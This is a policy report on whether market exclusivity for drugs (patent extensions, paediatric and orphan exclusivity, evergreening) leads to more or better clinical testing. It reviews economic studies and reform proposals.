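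The estimated loss of half a billion dollars a year for each new use is large, so a right that covered only the new use might be well worth granting if someone could enforce it. But by these estimates, extending protection for the whole drug would produce one additional use for every ten drugs that went five more years without generics, and patients would pay the higher price for all the existing uses in the meantime. Budish and colleagues didn't set out to evaluate such an extension, but their result makes it look like an expensive way to pay for research.

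Other estimates are higher. The cancer study's figure of 7 to 23 percent is for a one-year change in the lag, and it may reflect impatience as well as patents. A 2009 study by David Abrams estimated that patent filings rose 66 percent for each extra year of patent term, but it relied on an international agreement that also changed patent law in several other ways. New uses are improvements to an existing product, so research on wholly new drugs might respond more strongly to longer protection.

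### Studies that found no effect

Older research outside this setting mostly failed to find that stronger patents lead to more innovation. In *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years*, Lerner (2002) examined 177 changes in patent policy across 60 countries, including longer terms, lower fees and the extension of patents to products such as medicines. Lerner measured innovation by counting patent applications by residents of the country that had changed its law, including those they filed in Britain, where the rules had stayed fairly constant. Adjusted for the general trend, applications fell slightly when protection became stronger. The change in applications was more positive in richer countries and in those that had started with weak protection.

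*Do Stronger Patents Induce More Innovation?* (Sakakibara and Branstetter, 2001) studied a 1988 reform that allowed a Japanese patent to include many claims. Previously, each patent could cover only one independent claim. Most of the pressure for the reform came from the United States, so it was not simply a concession to firms that already planned to do more research. Interviews with patent managers and officials confirmed that protection had become broader. Yet among 307 Japanese firms, the study found no increase in research spending or innovative output that the reform could explain.

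The reform also gave drug makers back up to five years of patent life lost to safety and efficacy reviews. It is a limited test of such compensation, however, because most of the change concerned the breadth of patents and the 307 firms came from many industries. Sakakibara and Branstetter conclude only that firms respond little to changes in patent scope, which doesn't show that the length of protection is unimportant.

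These findings conflict with the drug studies less than they seem to. A change in one country's law affects only part of a global market, so it may matter little to a firm that sells everywhere. Lerner's measure is also indirect, since firms can do more research without filing more patents. More importantly, patents matter much more in some industries than in others. In a 1986 survey of 100 American firms, which Budish and colleagues cite, makers of textiles, rubber, vehicles and office equipment said they would have developed just as many of their recent inventions without patents, while drug companies said they would have dropped most of theirs. The model also predicts that a longer patent will change little where a firm can keep its methods secret.

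Strong protection may even hold research back. Lerner describes a model by James Bessen and Eric Maskin in which a firm must be active in a market to invent the next generation of a product. A patent that keeps rivals out of the market then also keeps them from making improvements, and the field can end up with less innovation than it would have had without patents. The two drug studies can't rule this out because they count what firms did with particular drugs or diseases, not what exclusivity kept others from attempting.

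### More trials and better trials

For drugs, there is reasonable evidence that protection affects the amount and direction of research. Firms stop looking for new uses when they can no longer profit from them, and they favour diseases with short trials. There is weaker evidence that an added year of exclusivity affects research, and the best estimate of its effect is small.

Neither study measures whether exclusivity makes a required test more rigorous. In both models, the disease and the regulator determine how long the trials must be, and the firm decides only whether to run them. To measure rigour, a researcher would have to compare drugs with more and less exclusivity on measures such as how many patients firms enrolled, how long they followed them, or how many dangers were discovered only after approval. The number of approved uses does not capture any of these, because a trial that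 barely satisfied the FDA counts as much as an excellent one.

More trials can still make patients safer. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug for uses the FDA has never approved, and they often do so on weak evidence. Many once gave hormone therapy to women after menopause to prevent heart disease, until large trials showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. If exclusivity leads a firm to test a use that is already common, patients learn something important that no rule required the firm to find out. This is the strongest support in the new-use study for a link between exclusivity and safety, but it concerns voluntary tests of a product already on sale, not the tests a firm must pass to start selling.

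The surrogate-endpoint result is less encouraging for anyone who wants longer tests, because research increased where regulators accepted an earlier and less direct sign of success. This seems to have worked well in the blood cancers, because survival improved too. It could mislead regulators in other diseases. The level of a protein called PSA rises with the extent of prostate cancer, but the protein does not drive the disease, so a drug that lowers PSA might not help patients live longer. A regulator that shortens tests to encourage investment has to know that the quicker measure is a good predictor of the outcome it cares about.

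Exclusivity could also make a firm less willing to look for problems. Budish and colleagues cite the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg, who suggests that companies hesitate to run new trials on a successful drug because a trial in a different group of patients might reveal side effects that reduce sales for every use. Eisenberg's evidence is qualitative, and nobody has measured how often this happens. But the more protected years a drug has left, the more its maker could lose if a trial found such side effects, so a longer period could discourage some tests while funding others.

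## Exclusivity paid directly for running tests

In 1997 the US Congress offered firms six more months without generic competition if they tested their drugs in children, whatever the results. It wanted to overcome firms' reluctance to run new trials of drugs that were already successful. A few other schemes also give protection in return for particular tests or data. All these schemes are a better guide to whether exclusivity can pay for testing than the ordinary patent extension, which a firm receives for trials it had to run anyway.

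### Studies in children

Doctors had long prescribed medicines for children with little evidence. Only about a quarter of the drugs marketed in the United States had enough data to support instructions for use in children, according to *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007). In 1994 the FDA encouraged firms to gather more data but did not require new studies, and very few followed. Congress then created paediatric exclusivity, which adds six months to the patents and other exclusivities that already protect a drug.

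To earn the six months of exclusivity, a firm needs a written request from the FDA that specifies the studies, including the disease, the number of children and the trial design. Firms usually start the process by proposing studies. By the end of August 2010 they had sent the agency 610 proposals, and 320 of the 394 written requests had followed one, according to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*. A firm may decline a request. If it completes the studies as specified, it gets the six months even if the drug does not work in children.

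This matters because unfavourable results are often the most useful. One company in the study by Li and colleagues ran eight trials of a drug for depression and anxiety. The trials did not show that the drug worked in children, and its label now carries the FDA's most prominent type of warning, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The agency's advisers recommended such warnings for antidepressants based mostly on data from trials that firms had run to earn paediatric exclusivity. Three-year exclusivity would have been a poor incentive for these trials because it rewards only studies that lead to an approval.

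Between 2002 and 2004, firms submitted studies of 59 drugs, covering 137 trials and almost 23,000 children. The labels of 20 drugs changed as a result. Twelve of the drugs had proved ineffective in children, nine labels gained new safety information and five gained new dosing instructions. Some drugs were in more than one group.

### What firms spent and earned

The six months of exclusivity apply to every use of a drug, so their value depends mainly on sales to adults. The cost of the trials depends on what the FDA asks for. Li and colleagues compared this value with the cost of the trials for nine drugs, each from a different area of medicine. They estimated the cost of the trials from the final study reports, and assumed that variable costs took half of net sales revenue and that firms paid 30 percent in tax.

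| Condition studied | Trials | US sales per year ($ million) | Cost of trials ($ million) | Net return after tax ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 3 | 3,985 | 10 | 508 |
| Depression and anxiety | 8 | 2,738 | 50 | 242 |
| Brittle bones | 2 | 1,990 | 11 | 208 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1 | 1,863 | 9 | 134 |
| Asthma and allergy | 2 | 1,683 | 20 | 178 |
| Tumours | 1 | 775 | 5 | 119 |
| Attention deficit disorder | 4 | 751 | 43 | 70 |
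| High blood pressure | 2 | 292 | 15 | 41 |
| Bacterial infection | 4 | 45 | 19 | −9 |

The antibiotic's trials cost almost twice as much as the reflux drug's, but the antibiotic's maker lost money while the reflux drug's maker gained half a billion dollars.

The median return of $134 million exaggerates what a typical firm earned. Five of the nine drugs sold more than $1 billion a year, compared with 13 of all 59. The median drug in the larger group sold about $181 million a year. On the study's assumptions, six months of those sales would bring in about $29 million after tax. Trials at the median cost of $12.3 million would reduce that by about $9 million after tax, leaving the firm about $20 million before discounting. That is still a good return, but far below the median for the nine drugs. The estimates also count all sales during the six months as a gain from the extension, although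 the original drug usually keeps some customers after generics arrive.

Later studies also found large returns. Sinha and colleagues (2018) examined 54 drugs that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012. *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) reports that firms had run 141 trials with 20,240 children. According to the abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, the trials led to 29 extensions of existing uses, three new uses, and new safety information for 16 drugs. The median investment was $36.4 million. Among the 48 drugs with financial data, the median net return was $176 million, and the typical firm gained 6.8 times what it had invested. However, a quarter of the drugs returned 0.8 times the investment or less.

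A nonprofit research network with public support often runs the trials for cancer drugs. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) covers four such drugs, whose makers invested $156 million and stood to receive $1.24 billion in extra revenue. The revenue figures count only the sales that generics would have taken, but they are revenue, not profit, and two of the four are projections. The maker of ruxolitinib needed two trials for an expected $741 million, while the maker of eribulin needed three for $42 million. Only one of the four drugs, dasatinib, gained an approved use in children.

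### Best sellers and children's medicines

If the reward depends on adult sales, firms may neglect the drugs that children need most. Olson and Yin (2018), in *Examining Firm Responses to R&D Policy*, tested this by comparing the studies the FDA requested with the ones firms completed. An earlier conference abstract, *Examining Firm Responses to Innovation Policy*, explains that they could separate the effect of a drug's total sales from the effect of how common the disease is among children because total sales mostly reflect adult use and have little connection with how common the disease is in children.

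Firms were more likely to complete studies of drugs with larger sales, but Olson and Yin found little evidence that a drug's medical importance to children made any difference. Firms also studied drugs that weren't best sellers, and the median drug in the 2002–2004 group had fairly modest sales.

Firms also favoured older drugs with less patent life remaining. Discounting helps explain this, because the six months are added to the end of a drug's protection and so are worth little to a firm when that end is far off. The makers of the four cancer drugs received their exclusivity 11 to 13 years after the FDA first approved the drugs. In that time, doctors may treat many children without the evidence that the reward eventually pays for.

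Some of the requested studies are also very small. *Mismatch between the cost to perform pediatric extension trials and the cost* (Love, Ress and Cassedy, 2023), a briefing for an advocacy group that campaigns against drug monopolies, lists examples. For the bladder drug mirabegron, the FDA asked for one study with six evaluable patients and another with at least 44. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, spent almost $2 billion on the drug in 2021. A year's spending doesn't measure the cost of a six-month extension, and a small study may be enough to answer the question. But the FDA does not publish an estimate of either the trial's cost or the extension's cost to the public, so it is hard to check whether a request is worth making.

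### Requiring the same studies

In 2003, Congress also passed the Pediatric Research Equity Act, which lets the FDA require studies in children when a firm seeks approval for a new drug or a new use. The act offers no exclusivity of its own. The firm must add the findings to the label whether or not they are favourable, according to *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*.

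The mandate produced more studies than the reward. Of 273 studies that firms completed between September 2007 and June 2010, 151 fell under the mandate alone and went ahead without any extra protection, 51 fell under the reward alone, and 71 fell under both. So 71 of the 122 studies that counted toward the reward were compulsory anyway. If a firm did only the compulsory study, the six months of exclusivity gave it extra profit for work it already had to do. Some of these firms may have done more than the mandate required, however, because a written request can include additional work.

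The mandate cannot simply replace the reward. It generally covers only the disease for which the firm seeks approval, so it may miss other diseases the drug could treat in children. It also exempts most drugs for rare diseases. The FDA often lets firms finish the studies after it has approved the drug for adults, when it can no longer withhold that approval to make them hurry.

Tests are even harder to require for drugs already on the market. In theory, the 2003 law allowed the FDA to require studies of these drugs if a firm refused a written request. But Senator Hillary Clinton said in 2007 that the procedure was so complex that the agency had never used it, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Kid Tested, Government Approved*. Li and colleagues likewise argue that the reward made possible studies that the FDA had little power to require. This is the best argument for rewarding tests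 with exclusivity, and it applies only to tests that the regulator cannot require.

### A gout drug and its competitors

Colchicine shows how much a small trial can cost the public when the reward removes existing competitors. Doctors have used it to treat gout for centuries. Because the drug was older than the modern rules, several American firms sold tablets that the FDA had never approved. In 2006 the agency's unapproved drugs initiative began pressing the makers of such drugs to apply for approval. Once one firm had an approved version, the FDA could order the others off the market, so the first firm to win approval could expect a period without competition.

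URL Pharma ran a one-week trial with about 185 gout patients, comparing the traditional high dose of colchicine with a lower dose and a placebo. Pain fell by at least half within a day for 38 percent of patients on the low dose, 33 percent on the high dose and 16 percent on the placebo. Diarrhoea affected 77 percent of patients on the high dose and 23 percent on the low dose. The company also studied how colchicine interacts with other medicines, some of which can raise it to dangerous levels in the blood.

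The FDA approved URL Pharma's tablet, Colcrys, in 2009 and granted it three years of exclusivity for gout attacks and seven for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease. The company received the seven years without running a new trial of whether the drug worked for the fever, relying instead on trials that other researchers had published decades earlier.

The price rose from about nine cents to $4.85 a tablet, as Kesselheim and Solomon reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010. They calculated that Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, might have to spend $50 million a year on the drug, up from about $1 million. URL Pharma sued other makers to stop their sales, and in 2010 the FDA ordered the remaining unapproved versions off the market.

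The trial did help patients, because many doctors had been prescribing a higher dose that caused more harm without working better. European specialists had already suggested lower doses in 2006, but with less evidence. The problem was the size and form of the reward. An ordinary patent leaves buyers no worse off than before the invention, because they can keep using what they already used. Here, buyers lost access to cheap tablets that had been sold for generations.

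Gupta and colleagues (2017) found that new testing was unusual across the wider initiative. They studied 34 drugs that it affected between 2006 and 2015. Nearly 90 percent of those that gained approval did so through literature reviews or studies showing equivalence to another product, without new clinical trials. Among 26 drugs with price data, the median increase in wholesale prices was 37 percent from the two years before approval or FDA action to the two years after. The number of drugs in shortage rose from 17 to 25. The study had no comparison group, and shortages were becoming more common across the United States for part of that time, so the initiative may not have caused all of the increase. The finding about evidence doesn't depend on a comparison group, and it means that firms could gain a market with fewer competitors while adding very little to what doctors knew.

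### Rare diseases

The seven years of exclusivity for familial Mediterranean fever came from the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which mainly covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Orphan exclusivity is a form of market exclusivity that generally prevents the FDA from approving the same drug for the same disease for seven years, but a different drug can still compete.

Orphan drug exclusivity often adds little to the patent protection a firm already has. *Ethical imperatives of timely access to orphan drugs* cites research that found the exclusivity extended the effective patent life of new orphan drugs by only 0.8 years on average. The Orphan Drug Act also offers research grants, exemption from application fees and a tax credit, which originally covered half the cost of clinical trials.

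Wesley Yin (2008), who is not Olson's co-author, studied how firms responded to the Act as a whole. New trials increased substantially and lastingly for the more common rare diseases, but only temporarily for the rarest. This fits the model of Budish and colleagues, since even a long monopoly may earn too little if a disease has very few patients. Yin's result is good evidence that incentives can lead to more trials, but it cannot show how many of them exclusivity would have produced without the tax credit.

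The limit on patient numbers also gives firms a reason to divide a common disease into smaller ones. A firm might seek orphan status for a cancer drug in patients with one mutation, then again in patients with another. In a 2009 follow-up study, Yin found that much of the response to the Act involved such subdivisions. Some are medically sound, because a drug that blocks the product of one mutation may do nothing for other patients. The FDA therefore asks why a drug would be unsuitable for other people with the disease. But where the science leaves room for choice, a firm gains by defining the group narrowly, and it may then test the drug in fewer kinds of patients than doctors will eventually treat.

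### An extra year for comparative trials

Europe's new pharmaceutical law comes closer to rewarding a better test. A firm can often win approval by showing that its drug works better than a placebo, which gives doctors little evidence on whether to prefer it to an existing treatment. According to Mondaq's *EU Pharma Package*, a drug with a new active substance can now earn an extra year of protection if the firm meets requirements for trials comparing it with another treatment. The firm must run these trials in several member states. The European Commission's 2023 proposal offered six months for using a suitable comparator.

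The reform cut every new drug's market protection from two years to one, so a firm that runs the comparative trials merely regains a year it used to get automatically. Offering that year as payment for evidence therefore costs the public less than it appears to.

For many drugs, the extra year of protection will be worth little. A drug that earns it has ten years of regulatory protection after approval, but a patent with a supplementary certificate lasts at least that long for any drug approved within 15 years of the patent filing. For those drugs, the extra year matters only if the patent fails in court or does not cover the drug. The year is worth most for drugs with weak patents or very long development, which are not necessarily the drugs for which doctors most need a comparison.

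EU governments adopted the package in September 2026 (The Brussels Times, *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions*, 2026). The new rules apply 24 months after the law enters into force, according to HSF Kramer's *Overview and Legislative Timeline* (2026), so they should take effect around the end of 2028. It will take longer to find out whether firms change their trials.

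### Data in exchange for an extension

In *The Second Patent Bargain*, Morten (2026) wants to attach a condition to the American patent extension. An inventor receives the original patent in return for explaining the invention to the public. When the Patent Office later extends the patent, the firm discloses almost nothing new, even though it now knows far more about how well the drug works. The office imposes a duty of disclosure on applicants, but it has defined the duty vaguely and has apparently never rejected an application for breaching it.

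Under Morten's proposal, the FDA would publish parts of the firm's clinical data on the day the extension takes effect. These would include its overview and summary of the evidence and its clinical study reports, which describe each trial in detail. Other researchers could use the original trial plans to check whether a firm had changed its measure of success after seeing the results. Morten cites a 2025 review that found clinical study reports often show smaller benefits and greater harms than journal articles.

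The firm has already prepared these documents for the FDA, so publishing them would cost little. Regulators in Europe and Canada publish the same kinds of documents, and Morten reports that no company is known to have used them to win approval for a copy in another country. Firms could remove genuine trade secrets, and a firm that still preferred secrecy could turn down the extension.

Morten also uses that choice to answer a legal objection. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and Lietzan has argued that forcing a firm to disclose trade secrets is such a taking. Morten replies that most of the material is not trade secret, and that a firm which accepts a valuable benefit on known terms has little reason to complain. The FDA would also have to avoid promising confidentiality when it receives the data.

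One of Morten's examples, eteplirsen, shows why the information could matter. The drug treats a form of muscular dystrophy and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but in Morten's account it has never shown a measurable benefit in a successful trial. Its patent received an extension of about three and a half years. A journalist whom Morten helped represent sued for the data behind the approval and obtained only part of it.

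The proposal would reward disclosure rather than additional trials. It might still improve the trials, since a firm that expects outsiders to read its plans and results has more reason to avoid a weak design. The firms with the most damaging data would have the strongest reason to refuse, but refusing could let generics arrive sooner, so few owners of best-selling drugs would probably do it. Morten cites an estimate that the extension for Gilead's HIV drug Genvoya and related products brought the company $10 billion in extra profits. Morten had represented an advocacy group that opposed that extension, but even a much smaller sum would be hard to give up.

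### What separated useful tests from windfalls

Paediatric exclusivity produced useful evidence largely because the FDA specified the studies and firms could earn the reward even if the results were negative. If the reward had depended on success, firms would have had less reason to test drugs they suspected might fail in children. The FDA did not specify studies in this way for colchicine's longest reward, seven years of exclusivity, which required no new trial of the drug's effect on familial Mediterranean fever.

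A regulator also needs to ask what would have happened without the exclusivity. Exclusivity adds nothing when the law already requires the study or others have already published the evidence. Europe's extra year is better designed in this respect, provided the comparative trials go beyond what a regulator would have required for approval.

The size of the reward is harder to get right, because a fixed period is worth far more for one drug than for another. Shortening the period for every drug would discourage the studies that were already least profitable and leave the largest windfalls mostly in place. Li and colleagues calculated that if the six months became three, the reflux drug's maker would still gain about $250 million, while the return on the blood-pressure drug would fall from $41 million to $15 million and the antibiotic's loss would grow.

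Excluding drugs with sales above a ceiling can limit the windfalls more directly. Europe's reform includes a transferable voucher that gives the developer of certain new antibiotics an extra year of protection to use on another drug or sell. Firms cannot use it on a product whose annual gross sales exceeded €490 million in the preceding four years, according to the Council of the EU. Sinha and colleagues suggest replacing the six months of exclusivity with a fixed award for each completed paediatric study, so that the reward would not depend on adult sales. Firms would also be paid when they finished the study rather than years later, so they would have less reason to delay it until the drug's patent was close to expiring.

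## How firms stretch protected periods

Firms can lengthen a drug's protection without giving the regulator any new evidence, mostly by obtaining more patents. Critics call this evergreening, and the industry calls it life-cycle management. The Cato Institute's *Evergreening Myth* points out that "evergreening" covers several practices. Some critics apply the term to any product with more than one patent. More often, they mean that a firm has launched a newer, separately patented version of its own drug and perhaps stopped selling the old one.

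### How a patent delays a generic

A drug's primary patent covers the active ingredient. Secondary patents cover other features, such as a formulation, a chemical variant or a way of using the drug. Hemphill and Sampat found that, on average, firms file primary patents 12 years before approval and secondary patents seven years before, so the secondary patents usually expire later. The share of newly approved drugs with at least one secondary patent rose from about half in the mid-1980s to nearly all by the mid-2010s.

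The originator must report its patents to the FDA, which lists them in the Orange Book without checking whether they are valid or cover the drug. For each listed patent, a generic maker must either wait for it to expire or declare that it is invalid or that the generic does not infringe it. Lawyers call this declaration a Paragraph IV challenge, after a clause in the 1984 Act.

If the originator promptly sues, the FDA cannot approve the generic for 30 months unless the generic maker wins sooner. This stay is automatic, and the originator faces no penalty for using it even if a court later finds the patent invalid. Hemphill and Sampat give the example of a drug with $1 billion in annual sales. If generics would take 80 percent of the market at a 40 percent discount, keeping them out for one year transfers about $320 million from buyers to the originator.

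Challenging a patent is expensive, and once one generic maker defeats it, all the others can benefit. The Act therefore gives the first challenger 180 days on the market before other generics may enter. For a best-selling drug, that reward can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The reward also makes it easier for an originator to pay for delay. The originator can settle the lawsuit by paying the first challenger to stay off the market until an agreed date. Both firms can gain, because a monopoly usually earns more than two competitors earn together. Paying one challenger can be enough, because later challengers have to wait for the first one's 180 days to run out and have less to gain from challenging the patent. In an ordinary settlement, the accused infringer pays the patent owner. A large payment in the other direction suggests that the originator is buying more delay than its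 patent would have secured, and the Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *FTC v. Actavis* in 2013. Courts have since struggled to decide what counts as a payment. Instead of paying cash, an originator may overpay for a service or promise not to sell its own unbranded version in competition with the challenger's.

In product hopping, the originator moves patients to a new version of a drug with stronger or longer protection before generics of the old version arrive. Pharmacists can generally substitute a generic only for the version it copies, so few prescriptions may be left for the generic when it reaches the market. Feldman (2023), in *Patent Term Extensions and the Last Man Standing*, gives the example of a company that put its existing pill inside a capsule that had no medical effect.

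### More patents and more challenges

*Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* (Durvasula and Ouellette, 2026) compares two drugs for lung disease. The FDA approved Singulair, an asthma drug, in 1998. Its only patent expired on 3 August 2012, and the FDA approved a generic that day, about 14 years after approving Singulair. The FDA approved Esbriet, which treats scarring of the lungs, in 2014. Esbriet eventually had 20 patents, the last of which would have expired almost 19 years after approval. But generic makers challenged the patents, and the first generic went on sale in 2022, only eight years after Esbriet's approval.

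Few drugs have as many patents as Esbriet, but the typical number has grown. In 1990 the median new drug had one patent with 15 claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. By 2014 the median new drug had seven patents with 141 claims. These figures leave out biologics, which probably have even more.

Patent challenges have increased too. According to Hemphill and Sampat, generic makers challenged at least one patent on 21 percent of the drugs approved between 1985 and 1987, and on nearly 80 percent of those approved between 2005 and 2010. They have good reason to concentrate on secondary patents, because in lawsuits that reached judgment, originators won 92 percent of the time on primary patents but only 32 percent on secondary ones. Many cases settle, so decided cases may not be typical, but a smaller set of cases from a time when settlements were rarer shows much the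 same pattern.

The two trends have roughly cancelled each other out. Durvasula and Ouellette distinguish between nominal exclusivity, which lasts from approval until a drug's last patent or other right expires, and actual exclusivity, which ends when the FDA approves the first generic. If no generic appears, they treat the two as equal. Average actual exclusivity stayed at around 12 years for drugs approved between 1985 and 2014 and, if anything, fell slightly. For drugs that got their first generic between 2000 and 2023, Hemphill and Sampat found an average of 13.0 years, compared with 17.5 years on paper.

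Actual exclusivity varies widely around this average. Of the roughly 780 drugs in Durvasula and Ouellette's data, 60 had more than 20 years and 121 had less than seven. A firm deciding whether to pay for a trial of a new use can't be sure how long it will have to earn the money back, and Durvasula and Ouellette suspect that this uncertainty discourages some trials.

The extra patents may still have an effect even if the average is stable. Among drugs approved in the same year, each additional patent is associated with about half a year more nominal exclusivity and about two months (0.18 years) more actual exclusivity. At that rate, a drug with seven patents would go about a year longer without generics than a drug with one. This is only a correlation, and firms may take out more patents on drugs that would have gone longer without generics anyway.

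Gupta (2024) tried to isolate cause and effect for novel drugs approved between 1985 and 2010, and found a larger effect. Flaws in patent rights that let firms alter the length of their monopolies delayed generics by an average of three years per drug. The more novel drugs gained more time, as they would in a well-designed system, but the added time led to very little extra drug development. If Gupta is right, the average protected period has stayed level partly because firms' efforts to prolong protection offset the growing number of challenges. Without those efforts, generics might now arrive sooner than they did in the 1980s.

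Hemphill and Sampat found that 40 percent of the 399 drugs that still had a listed patent in 2019 had only secondary patents left. Those drugs accounted for about a quarter of the group's recorded sales, so even a complete ban on secondary patents would have left most sales under a primary patent.

### What the extra patents are for

Durvasula and Ouellette found little evidence for the claim, made by drug companies and their defenders, that each patent protects a real improvement and that firms need the protection to recover what the improvement cost. Drugs with more patents did not get better ratings from French regulators, who grade how much benefit a new drug offers. These drugs may have reached somewhat more patients in their first five years, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. However, fewer than half of all the drugs studied had a French rating, and a rating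 given at approval doesn't measure later improvements.

Durvasula and Ouellette therefore also counted the changes the FDA approved later. Drugs with more patents gained significantly more changes such as a tablet in place of a capsule, but not significantly more new uses or patient groups. Changes of the first kind can help patients, but firms can also use them for product hopping.

The best evidence in favour of large patent portfolios is that each additional patent was associated with about 4 percent more clinical trials after approval. Patents may have encouraged those trials, but the trials may equally have produced patentable findings, or high sales may have led the firm to invest in both patents and trials.

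Firms might use secondary patents to recover the testing time that the 1984 extension does not return. If so, drugs with a longer commercialization lag, which Durvasula and Ouellette measured from the first patent filing to approval, should have more patents. They found no significant relationship, whether they counted patents, claims or years of patent protection. This is the most important result for compensating exclusivity. A drug that needed only short trials can have as many patents as one that spent a decade in trials. The result doesn't rule out that some firms use patents to recover testing time, but there is no sign that stacking patents generally makes up for it.

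Durvasula and Ouellette conclude that firms collect patents mainly to defend against challenges from generic makers, and that the extra patents give generic makers more reason to bring them. They don't try to establish which came first. One piece of evidence is that owners let nearly half of all patents in the Orange Book lapse early, although a large company pays only $14,470 in fees to keep one in force for its whole term. A lapsed patent may still have been useful for a time, since its owner has little reason to keep paying once generics have arrived. On average, a firm's shares rose more when it received a secondary patent than when it received the drug's first one, even though later inventors cited the secondary patents less. This suggests that secondary patents are often valuable to their owners but contribute less to further research.

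The lawsuits cost an estimated $2 to $4 billion a year. By the mid-2010s, firms were fighting nearly 300 cases a year over patents in the Orange Book. A survey by a lawyers' association put the cost to each side at $4.3 million through discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, and $6.1 million through trial and appeal. Durvasula and Ouellette regard their total as a minimum because it leaves out legal work done before anyone files a suit, but cases that settle early cost less than assumed in these figures. The drugs that Hemphill and Sampat examined for 2019 had $134 billion in sales, so the lawsuits cost between 1.5 and 3 percent of that.

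### The dispute over the 19-year figure

Feldman reports a much longer average monopoly, 18.9 years, for 236 drugs that had been on the market for at least ten years and on which Medicare and Medicaid spent at least $10 million in 2019. Patents on the active ingredient, including any extension, protected these drugs for an average of 13.5 years after approval, close to the 14-year limit Congress had set for extended patents. But 91 percent of the drugs with an extended patent had some other protection that expired later, by an average of 7.8 years. Feldman concludes that companies have gamed the patent system, and wants to limit the additional patents and exclusivities a drug can get after receiving an extension.

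Feldman's 18.9 years is a nominal figure, because it runs until the last right expires and ignores successful challenges. By this method, Esbriet had almost 19 years of protection, but the first generic went on sale after eight. Durvasula and Ouellette's data give only about five years, because their count ends when the FDA first approved a generic in 2019, three years before one went on sale. Nominal exclusivity can therefore greatly overstate the time a drug spends without competition, but actual exclusivity, as researchers usually measure it, can understate it.

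Hemphill and Sampat found that drugs with higher sales have more patents and longer nominal protection, but also attract more challenges and face generics sooner. Nominal protection and the actual time before generics arrive therefore differ most for the kind of drug that Feldman studied. Feldman's estimate that the added protection costs society at least $53.6 billion has the same problem, because it assumes that no generic arrives until every right has expired.

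The University of Akron's *Pharmaceutical “Nominal Patent Life” Versus “Effective Patent Life,” Revisited* (2024) reports that many other studies of evergreening also rely on the expiry date of the last patent. Lietzan and Acri (2023), in *Solutions Still Searching for a Problem*, object that such data are irrelevant to the question. They think Congress should not change the law until researchers have found out when the first generic of each active ingredient arrived and what determined that date. *Evidence on Drug Patents, Not Metaphors* (2026), a RealClearHealth opinion piece defending drug patents, reports that Lietzan and Acri checked more than 200 entries in a database Feldman had created and found that generics had arrived seven years earlier on average than the database predicted. Patent lawyers writing in the magazine *Landslide* (2025) add that the link between the number of patents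 on a drug and the competition it faces is far from clear.

Lietzan and Acri are right that the 19-year figure is a poor guide to when generics arrive, but that does not show that the additional patents are harmless. Gupta's study provides some of the evidence they ask for, estimating that firms themselves caused three years of the delay. The date of the first generic also misses most of the effect of product hopping, because even if a generic of the old pill arrives on time, most patients may already be taking the new one.

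### A single period that starts at approval

Some reforms would keep the present system but make weak patents less useful. Hemphill and Sampat suggest that the Patent Office re-examine, much more carefully, each patent that a firm lists in the Orange Book. This would be manageable, because the 2023 edition had only 645 newly listed patents. They also suggest making an originator pay if it blocks a generic with a patent that turns out to be invalid, and point to a similar rule in Australia.

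Durvasula and Ouellette want to replace the system with a single period of exclusivity for each qualifying drug, starting at approval, during which the FDA would not approve generics. In return, the firm would give up the right to enforce its patents against generic makers and would help them enter the market when the period ended. Longer trials would no longer shorten a drug's protection, and generic makers would no longer have to fight patents.

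They doubt that changes to patent law could achieve the same result, because a firm that waits to see how well its drug works may lose the chance of a patent. In one case, a court ruled against a patent on using a drug to prevent strokes because an earlier publication had described a planned trial, even though the trial had not yet shown whether the drug worked. The main trial results are available by the time the FDA approves a drug, so the law could make protection depend on them.

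Durvasula and Ouellette show how Congress might choose the length of the period, using a model like that of Budish and colleagues but without discounting. In their model, the shortest period that makes a drug worth developing is c ÷ (p × π), where c is the development cost, p is the chance of success and π is the yearly profit. They apply this formula to four imaginary drugs, each with a 10 percent chance of success and a useful life of 20 years. The health benefit in the table is the yearly value of each drug's improvement over existing treatments.

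| Drug | Cost of development ($ million) | Yearly profit ($ million) | Yearly health benefit ($ million) | Years of exclusivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 800 | 8,500 | 3.75 |
| B | 600 | 500 | 3,600 | 12 |
| C | 200 | 750 | 500 | 2.7 |
| D | 400 | 800 | 200 | 5 |

Drug D would be profitable for its maker but would cost society more than it is worth. Durvasula and Ouellette would exclude most such drugs by requiring a minimum health benefit for each patient. A five-year protected period is long enough for firms to develop A and C, and a 15-year period leads them to develop B too. B adds about $5 billion in value to society, but A and C stay expensive for ten more years, and the patients who can't afford them lose benefits worth $2.7 billion. The longer period is worthwhile in this example, but it might not be with a different set of drugs.

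They suggest a starting point of 12 years, which matches both the present average and the period for biologics. Alternatively, Congress could begin with a shorter period and lengthen it when a firm supplies more evidence of how much its drug helps patients. A firm would then earn extra protection for what its tests showed rather than how long they took.

The plan builds on the MODDERN Cures Act, which Congress never passed. The bill had 95 cosponsors, almost evenly split between the parties, when members reintroduced it in 2013. It would have given drugs for unmet medical needs 15 years of exclusivity if their makers waived their patents against generics. Hemphill told a House committee that firms would choose the 15 years only if they expected less protection from their patents, so the new period would be "a floor, not a ceiling".

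Durvasula and Ouellette's plan has the same problem, because it too would leave the choice to the firm. A compulsory waiver could conflict with World Trade Organization rules, which require countries to offer 20-year patents in all fields of technology, and American courts might treat it as an unconstitutional taking of property. Any new exclusivity, whether for drugs or for AI models, could simply add to the rights firms already have.

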